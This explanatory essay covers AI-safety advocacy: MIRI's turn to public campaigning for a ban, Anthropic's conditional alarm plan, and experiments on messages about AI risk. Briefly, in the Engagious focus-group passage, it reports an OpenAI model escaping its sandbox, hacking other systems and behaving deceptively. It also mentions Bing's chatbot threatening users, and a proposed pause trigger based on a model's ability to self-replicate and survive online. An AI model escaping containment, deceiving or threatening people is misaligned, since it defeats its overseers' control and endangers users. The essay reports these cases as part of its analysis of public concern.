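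The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A MIRI employee, answering comments on the update, wrote that without it he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention." One reader thought MIRI had given up too early, estimating that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can look hopeless for years because everyone in it has the wrong concept. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The chance of such a mistake is a good reason to fund people with unusual ideas, but it doesn't guarantee that one of them will succeed before the companies do.

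Wei Dai argued that MIRI had been overconfident before. In 2011 it thought it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and now it seemed equally sure that nobody could solve alignment in time. Dai still supported something like a pause, but on much weaker premises. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value through an alignment failure at about 50%, and the chance of losing it even if alignment succeeds also at 50%. If every alignment failure is fatal, the total risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. A third of that risk comes from what people would do with an AI that obeyed them, so solving the technical problem would not remove that part.

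Dai suggested telling the public about this too, for example by arguing that humans cannot yet be trusted with godlike power. The MIRI employee thought that would be dangerous, because a government that believes its enemies could control a superintelligence will conclude that it could control one itself, and will try to build one first. The same objection applies to campaigning for friendly AI, since telling a general that a safe superintelligence is possible gives him a reason to want one before anyone else has it.

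The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* includes a note on Lisa Thiergart's disagreement, from inside MIRI, with the new priorities. She expected little from regulation in the next one to three years. She thought MIRI would do more good by producing technical evidence for government scientists and company decision-makers than by making philosophical arguments to the public. Readers of the update on the Effective Altruism Forum had a more practical concern. They questioned whether a staff hired to do mathematics could learn to do politics.

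### Friendly AI in the footnotes

MIRI never concluded that superintelligence was undesirable. It gave its objective as "Shut it Down" in its May 2024 communications strategy, but added in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic and that humanity should build it once people know how to do so safely. Bourgon's update has a similar footnote, and he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point. On its About page, MIRI calls for a stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved."

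MIRI still believes that people would want a friendly AI, but it denies that anyone can build one now, so its case for friendly AI has become a case for delay. Voters have to support the delay first, and they will hear about the benefits of friendly AI later, if at all.

They might reasonably ask what researchers would do with a pause. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter raised this question when MIRI was cutting back its own alignment research. The reader argued that a pause is useful because researchers can use the time, so MIRI should want to sponsor work on the problems that need solving. MIRI still supports some of this work, but Soares and Yudkowsky think that people of present-day intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They would rather make people smarter, perhaps by copying human brains into computers, and let the smarter people solve it.

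In 2006 Yudkowsky had dismissed a plan like this because he expected somebody to build an AI first. A worldwide halt would remove that competitor, but it would have to last a long time. One reader thought selecting embryos to make people smarter would take decades or generations. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, but even that child would need at least twenty years to become a researcher.

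Near-human AIs might shorten the wait by helping with alignment research. In the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the danger, readers discussed a period of perhaps three years when such AIs would exist but superintelligence would not. One defender of MIRI's thesis doubted that hurried research in that period would save anyone, and asked whether it would change the conclusion anyway. It could, because a government that expects AI to solve alignment will want to stop later than one that doesn't.

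### Why MIRI would not soften the message

People who wanted MIRI to succeed advised its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, to be more diplomatic. They told her to stay within the "Overton window," the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss, and to save her credibility for when she needed it. She refused, and wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

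She gave three reasons. Many other groups were already taking the diplomatic approach, and some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but spoke more mildly in public. Audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions. Most importantly, she thought a mild message could not produce a strong enough law, because lawmakers compromise. A tax cut half the size gives roughly half the benefit, but a ban on superintelligence that exempts armies may give none if one military project can kill everyone. MIRI therefore needed officials who understood why they should not make the usual concessions.

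This follows from MIRI's premises, but a coalition partner who rejects one of them has little reason to go along. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may welcome a law that cuts it to 5%. MIRI did make one smaller request. If governments would not stop AI now, it asked them to build an "off switch," meaning the legal powers and control over computing that would let them stop it later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its governance team compared this path with three others: light regulation much like today's, an American project to take control of AI worldwide, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI. The team judged that only the off switch followed by a halt avoided an unacceptable risk.

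Duleba also listed things MIRI would leave to others, including protests and frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. She thought nobody could safely demonstrate the abilities that worry MIRI most, because by the time an AI had them it would be too late.

### False starts and a bestseller

The first year went slowly. According to Howe, in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team grew from two people to about five but missed its launch dates for a new website. Staff agreed about AI but disagreed about audiences. Senior people knew the ways clever readers go wrong with MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining hard ideas to ordinary people, and each group doubted that the other's drafts would work. By spring Duleba thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. She tried to settle some of it by watching how people who knew different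 amounts about AI reacted to each step of the arguments. Journalists also asked for fewer interviews than in 2023. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, and Howe wrote that in 2025 they would rather publish early, even if the work was a little awkward.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods "remotely like current techniques," based on anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They emphasize that developers "grow" modern AI instead of crafting it. Their thesis does not rule out a friendly AI built by other methods or with much better understanding, but the title omits this qualification, and far more people will see the title than read the book.

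In a December appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that interviews with the authors had drawn millions of views. Some reviewers called the book essential, while others dismissed it. Its endorsers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Not all of them accepted its thesis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, recommended the book but said he was skeptical that AI was heading toward human extinction. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* also mentions members of Congress, officials and their staff who praised the manuscript privately but declined to comment publicly.

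After publication, several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI's governance team had drafted a treaty to go with the book, for interested officials to read next. But MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect, and still hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. When readers asked for evidence that the strategy was succeeding, a staff member said MIRI planned to try things it had never tried before, so apart from the book, its past offered little guidance. By then, researchers had started testing messages about AI risk in experiments, which give better evidence than sales figures.

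MIRI's 2025 fundraiser did not suggest a mass movement either. MIRI was addressing the public, but it still depended on persuading a few rich people. It wanted $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million from 350 donors, plus a matching grant of $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 195 of the donors were new. Then an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined.

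### Anthropic's condition for raising the alarm

Anthropic published its *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter. The company described three possibilities for how hard alignment is, and did not claim to know which is true. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one.

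Anthropic planned to find out which of these was true by studying the most advanced models, which it would have to build. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic case, the company would publish it and "sound the alarm" so that governments could prevent dangerous AI. If alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, the response might include halting AI progress while researchers worked on alignment.

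MIRI wants development to stop until somebody shows that it is safe, while Anthropic would continue until somebody shows that it can't be made safe. Anthropic did promise to keep that pessimistic case in mind until it had enough evidence against it. The advantage of its approach is that the public would get a warning backed by experiments, from a company with a lot to lose by giving it. But that stake is also a weakness, because the company deciding whether the evidence is bad enough makes its money from the technology. Anthropic also warned that signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot.

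In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left in September 2026, Anthropic's alignment lead shared some of his concerns and acknowledged that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligence. MIRI considers that admission enough reason to stop, but under the 2023 plan it isn't, because a company in the intermediate case would not have a solution yet either.

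### Can mass outreach be honest?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that a campaign aimed at millions of people would probably do more harm than good. He acknowledged that it might slow AI down, but expected it to do so only by creating a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs that implies that AGI is risky," and he thought it was unrealistic to hope for better. He also worried that rules made under public pressure would mostly bind the careful companies, and that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, making dangerous AI easier to build when the pause ended.

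Another advocate answered that an honest message could be very simple. Voters don't need to understand neural networks to notice that companies are trying to build something smarter than people and that experts disagree about whether this will kill everyone. The advocate argued that voters can reasonably ask the companies to wait until someone understands the problem, because people would lose some time if stopping were a mistake but may lose everything if continuing is. The advocate still wanted campaigners to be extremely careful, because the first version of an argument that people hear tends to stick.

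The reply rebuts the claim that outreach has to deceive, but it needs one more premise. Otherwise, people could use the same reasoning to stop a particle collider whenever a crank predicted disaster. AI is different because many of the people who build it take the danger seriously, and outsiders can check this. The MIRI employee who answered Dai made a similar point about officials. They can find good evidence that alignment is unsolved, that experts have no agreed plan, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure, but they can't easily find out whether a solution is generations away.

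The book's message is much stronger than this. Yudkowsky and Soares sincerely believe that everyone will die, but they could still be wrong. If the true risk is 20%, their readers now hold a false belief, even though nobody lied to them. One reader worried that if alignment then appeared to make progress, the public might not be able to tell whether the progress was real, and would stop trusting MIRI about other dangers as well. The MIRI employee thought MIRI should say what it believes regardless, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

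In September 2023, an anonymous researcher at a large AI company raised a more practical objection. The researcher wanted a conditional pause, which would begin when a model passed a test of dangerous ability. One possible trigger was a model that could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on the internet, with 80% reliability. But the researcher argued that a campaign can get only about five words across to the public, which is enough for "pause AI" but not for a description of the test. The researcher also expected companies under public pressure to favor safety work that looks good over detailed technical work that is hard to explain. For example, if the public turned against one training method, a company might switch to a more dangerous one that the public hadn't heard of.

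Waiting has risks too. *Cause Exploration Prizes Expanding communication about AGI* argues that if advocates keep quiet until they have a list of good policies, people who want to speed AI up may reach the public first. Events can also force the subject on everyone. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and *AI scares and changing public beliefs* urged safety researchers to be ready to respond to the next such scare without fear-mongering.

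### Fear of the safe kind

A movement that succeeds by frightening people may also reject a safe superintelligence when someone offers one, as Yudkowsky feared in 2001. Opposition to genetically modified crops suggests that his fear was reasonable. Scientists engineered Golden Rice to supply vitamin A, which many poor children lack. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021 after its regulators found it safe, but opponents went to court, and in 2024 judges revoked the permit.

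Broadening the coalition could make this worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that campaigners should take up ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, which are connected to the fear of losing control. This would bring in many more people, but those who joined because they feared losing their jobs would not be reassured by a friendly AI that can do every job better than a person.

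People who fear a technology don't always reject it. In the early 1960s people learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work before selling them, and by strengthening the safety rules. Americans kept taking new drugs because an agency they mostly trusted checked each one against a standard set in advance.

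Nobody has written such a standard for superintelligence. Bourgon conceded in his footnote that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to go ahead, and gave this as a reason to prefer making humans smarter. The signatories of the October 2025 statement tried to name conditions for lifting a ban. Without a test that people accept in advance, a campaigner who later says a particular superintelligence is friendly will be asking the public to trust her, after years of telling them not to trust companies that made the same claim.

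## What experiments show about changing minds on AI risk

When Muehlhauser compared pamphlets in 2013, he had to guess how many readers would respond. Others have since given the public essays, headlines and talks about AI risk and measured what changed. A short message usually makes people a little more worried. It is less clear whether worried people then support a law or do anything to get one passed. Hardly any of the messages argued that someone could build a safe superintelligence.

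### Essays and headlines

The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, tested five essays on about 3,600 readers of his site, Slate Star Codex. He assigned each reader one essay based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that advanced AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names and asked readers to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

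Concern rose by about half a point on average. The four essays on AI did about equally well, and all did better than the placebo. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers who had known only a little about the subject, but this was not clearly different from the change among everyone else. In October, Alexander invited the participants back for the *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*. About a third didn't return, but among those who did, roughly two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

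The participants liked Alexander's writing, and 60% already knew the debate fairly well. One reader objected that people may politely raise their answers when someone they like is trying to persuade them. Alexander had asked only half of the participants for their views beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier number to raise, and both halves moved in the same way. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because people with no earlier number could still give a higher answer to be polite.

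Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. The average rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. But Alexander told respondents to assume "no particular efforts to avert this." As one reader pointed out, someone could expect hostility by default and still stay calm because clever people would work on the problem. Alexander reported no question about whether they would succeed.

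Some critics of the danger case say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines.

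The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. When people in the third experiment answered on a ten-point scale instead, the rise was 0.31, but it could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of things they had tested.

Headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. A campaigner can probably warn about extinction without making people care less about present harms such as biased software.

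Both studies found small effects. Alexander's essays moved people by about 6% of the full scale, and the headlines moved them by 3% to 7%. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that a long argument works much better than a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each person only once, so it is unknown whether the effect of the headlines lasted even a day.

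### The Harvard book talk

On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

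For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

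The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People also became slightly more confident in their risk estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

People who were new to the arguments changed their views the most. The last column gives the average change in percentage points, and the bottom row includes one person who had never heard the arguments before.

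| How much people had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have taken more from Kestin's counterargument that language models learn from human writing and so might interpret human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. If so, safe AI could be easier to achieve than Soares thinks. This is one of the few arguments for the friendly AI case in any of these studies, but two people are too few to show that it persuaded anyone.

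People who choose to attend a talk about why AI will kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than their neighbors are. This audience's median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Almost everyone in the audience already agreed about the global priority, so the talk could hardly have increased agreement. It could have had a larger effect on ordinary voters, or none.

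There was also no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of the rest of the evening. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour in a room full of worried people, or because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. Kestin and Soares compared only people who answered both, so the average couldn't rise just because unimpressed people left early, but the people who answered both may still be the ones who liked the talk. They also asked about prior familiarity only at the end. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might have decided that she hadn't known much before, which could explain some of the pattern in the table.

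With more applicants than seats, the organizers could have assigned seats by lottery and surveyed the applicants who didn't get one. They could also have surveyed everyone again a month later, as Alexander did.

Results also depend on how researchers ask about change. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read, then asked how it had affected them. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, only a third of the audience gave a higher estimate after an hour than they had before. It is easy to say yes when someone asks whether his text changed your mind, and 20 of Wilson's participants were his friends and family.

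### From worry to support, and from support to action

People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily want a particular law, and even those who do may not write to a senator about it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

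People may not need much fear of extinction to support a law on AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. The participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The six included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off an AI in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific rules better than "more regulation." None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, which voters might need a stronger reason to support.

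Engagious had trouble making an AI catastrophe believable. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox," the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

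Engagious concluded that the incident had made the difference. That seems plausible, but the August script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it dropped an unconvincing claim that AI makes people dumber. Engagious gave no figures for the size of the effect, so its work is a good source of ideas to test but a weak measure of how well they work.

There is more disagreement about what makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (danger to humanity's survival). Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall,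 but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should not try to mobilize the general public by warning of extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. Their ranking doesn't quite establish that conclusion, because people are not always good judges of what will move them, and a message ranked last out of 18 might still be more effective than no message. Headlines about catastrophe did raise concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so people don't simply ignore them.

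A British experiment gives stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had complained in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that majorities worry about AI and hardly anyone campaigns about it. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms in March 2026 and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. (A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, since the index compares harms with one another.)

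More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This is the only result here that measures an action rather than an answer to a question. But the figure covers all participants, and without a separate figure for those who read nothing about AI, we can't tell how many would have signed anyway.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the difference in numbers means little. The more interesting difference is that the townspeople were opposing a specific project that they had the power to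 stop.

### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied this difference for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a paper on fear in public speech, summarizes Kim Witte's 1992 theory that people who hear about a threat judge both how bad it is and whether they can do anything about it. According to the theory, people who feel threatened but able to act tend to protect themselves, while those who feel threatened and helpless may deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. One of Alexander's readers had a friend who became a climate skeptic because he found climate change too terrifying to deal with.

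In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear messages, with about 27,000 participants. On average, a fear message shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who saw it ahead of about 61% of those who didn't. The effect was about 0.4 when the message also told people they could do something that would work, and about 0.2 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear messages backfired, which is somewhat reassuring for campaigners who have no remedy to offer.

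It is not obvious what counts as a remedy for AI. A smoker can quit, but no voter can make a superintelligence safe by herself. She can call her senator, which will seem worthwhile if she thinks other people will call too and that the law would work. A ban can therefore serve as the remedy, so the case that AI is dangerous doesn't need friendly AI for this purpose, but it does need people to believe the ban would work. If a campaigner tells voters about Bourgon's doubts that policy will work, they still hear about the threat but lose most of the remedy.

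The prospect of friendly AI could encourage people to act or discourage them. "Scientists could make this safe if Congress paid for the research and held the companies back" gives listeners something to ask for, while "Scientists are making this safe" gives them a reason to stop worrying and do nothing. The theory predicts that the first message would produce more action than fear alone, but it gives no reason to expect that from the second.

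The closest test of this on AI is Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, which randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

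The fear article raised people's sense of danger the most. After reading it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt hopeful while reading tended to support the pause less.

By contrast, all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. The hope article raised it most, apparently because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective. This is roughly what the research on fear would predict, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, an experiment like this would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 30% of the time. That is the amount a remedy seems to add in Tannenbaum's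 results.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the hopeful article may have made it more convincing. If the results hold up, hopeful messages help a campaign for regulation but hurt a campaign for a pause. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to tell voters that superintelligence is too dangerous to build now but that a safe one is possible later.

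Campaigners have also combined fear with a remedy for job losses. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes tests of more than a thousand political videos. Videos that attacked corporations over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One example warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promised a guaranteed new job, protected income and health care. Blue Rose reported no version of this script without the promises, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The reported effect is also on support for a party, not for a policy on AI.

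### The message that is still untested

More than 20,000 people took part in the studies described here, and nearly everything they read or heard about AI's future was about danger. None of the reported results shows whether a message can persuade people that someone could build a friendly AI or that an examiner could recognize one.

Three of the tests used messages fairly close to the claim that a safe superintelligence is possible. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about AI's benefits, but an AI can be useful without being safe. Johanna's hope article described efforts to reduce the risks of AI, which is a weaker claim. Engagious also played its groups a script that opposed new safety rules and promised extraordinary gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. The participants did not believe many of these promises.

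This is discouraging for the case for friendly AI, which depends on similar promises. But people may have been reacting to who usually makes them. When Blue Rose Research asked Americans whether they trusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, 56% distrusted the statement and 36% trusted it. People might be more receptive to the same promise from a scientist who had spent years warning about AI, particularly if she explained what could go wrong and how anyone would check.

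A direct test would not be hard to run. All participants would read the same warning about superintelligence, and one group would read nothing else. A second group would also read how a ban could work and how to support it. A third would instead read the best available argument that researchers could make a superintelligence safe with enough time and money, and a fourth would read both. The experimenters would then ask participants whether they thought a safe superintelligence was possible and whether they wanted one, and invite them to sign real petitions for a ban and for research funding.

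If the added text makes a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, each group would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting it between any two groups. If the difference is half that, each group would need about 1,600, or roughly 6,300 people in all, which is far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The comparison between the second and fourth groups would matter most to advocates of friendly AI. If fewer people signed the petition for a ban after reading that a safe superintelligence was possible, the two campaigns would be competing for the same voters.

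## The October 2025 call for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in."

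The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the call, along with people who seldom agree. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the organizers hoped to reach President Trump's supporters through Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, reported more than 1,000 other signatories on the morning of the launch. The list later grew to 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition. The institute's website now dates its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), to March 2026, but Fortune and Bloomberg covered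 the launch in October 2025.

### Stopping first and deciding later

MIRI wanted much the same thing, but it had mentioned the hope of eventually building a friendly AI only in footnotes. The October 2025 call included the conditions for lifting the ban in the demand itself. To support the ban, voters need to believe only that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe. If scientists later agreed that someone could build it safely, voters would then decide whether they wanted it.

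The October 2025 call puts the burden of proof on developers. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The call also avoids the false confidence that worried Yudkowsky in 2006, because a voter can support the ban without trusting anyone's design. It gives the public the right of refusal that Hibbard wanted in 2003.

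The signatories do not agree on whether the ban should ever end. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to advance safely toward superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need for superintelligence, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that conservatives had signed because they didn't want workers to depend on handouts, and that religious leaders saw no reason to help atheists build a new god. A proof of safety would not address either objection, so anyone who wanted to lift the ban would need a different coalition from the one that called for it.

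### Who would say that the conditions are met

The institute did not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. Company researchers know the systems best but have money at stake, and a panel without them would leave out many leading experts. Tegmark has suggested independent experts with no financial interest, like those who review new drugs. That could work, but it is a weaker test than broad consensus, because a drug regulator can approve a product while many scientists still object.

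Even complete agreement among experts might not settle whether to build superintelligence. Suppose they all thought that a particular system had a 1% chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and science can't determine whether possible cures for cancer and aging would justify it. Tegmark's own example is nuclear power, where he said a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, a threshold that somebody had to choose.

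The scientific condition is also stricter than it looks. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is a prediction about the builders as well as the design. They might think a careful project would succeed and still expect a company in a race to cut corners. "Controllably" would rule out some kinds of friendly AI, such as the machine Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, which would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes and would not take orders from anyone. A superintelligence that people can control would raise Hibbard's old question of which people control it.

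Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress, and the public could be that of one country or of the whole world. One signatory argued in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. If that is right, a vote in the United States alone would not be enough.

Companies might also try to manufacture public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, recalled colleagues saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI." A poll could not easily distinguish carefully considered support from support produced by a good advertising campaign.

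The ban is supposed to stay in place until both conditions are met. If scientists agreed that a design was safe, the public could still legitimately reject it, though governments would be tempted to build it anyway. The opposite case is more dangerous, because voters who wanted superintelligence badly enough could elect people who would repeal the ban while scientists were still objecting.

### What the 64% wanted

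The institute released a poll along with the statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online from September 29 to October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers both "expert-level AI," which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI," which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks."

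| How people should develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | 40% | 34% |
| A middle group that Bryson Gillette called "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it once it was safe. Its press release described all 64% as believing that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable." That is wrong about the 30%, who make up nearly half of the group, and the answers they all chose from did not mention scientists. The institute's longer summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), mentions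 both groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two percentages separately and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

Only the 34% asked for anything like a friendly AI, and they wanted it to be safe and controllable, not to act for everyone's good. If a proof of safety satisfied all of them, and nobody in the two more favorable groups changed their minds, up to 66% of Americans might accept building such an AI. If half of the 34% distrusted the proof, that figure would fall to 49%. Such distrust is likely, since one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

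Bryson Gillette counted everyone who wanted to wait for safety as "not bought in," although these people would accept superintelligence on roughly the terms the institute proposed.

Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence." He got this by subtracting the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. His 95% therefore includes everyone in the middle group and about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes.

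Respondents also gave different answers when they rated policies one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until safety is proven had 64%, coincidentally the same as the headline figure. At least 37% must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause followed by regulation, but others may have approved of anything that sounded careful. Among people who use AI every day, 39% supported unrestricted development, so the 5% figure depends a lot on how Bryson Gillette asked the question.

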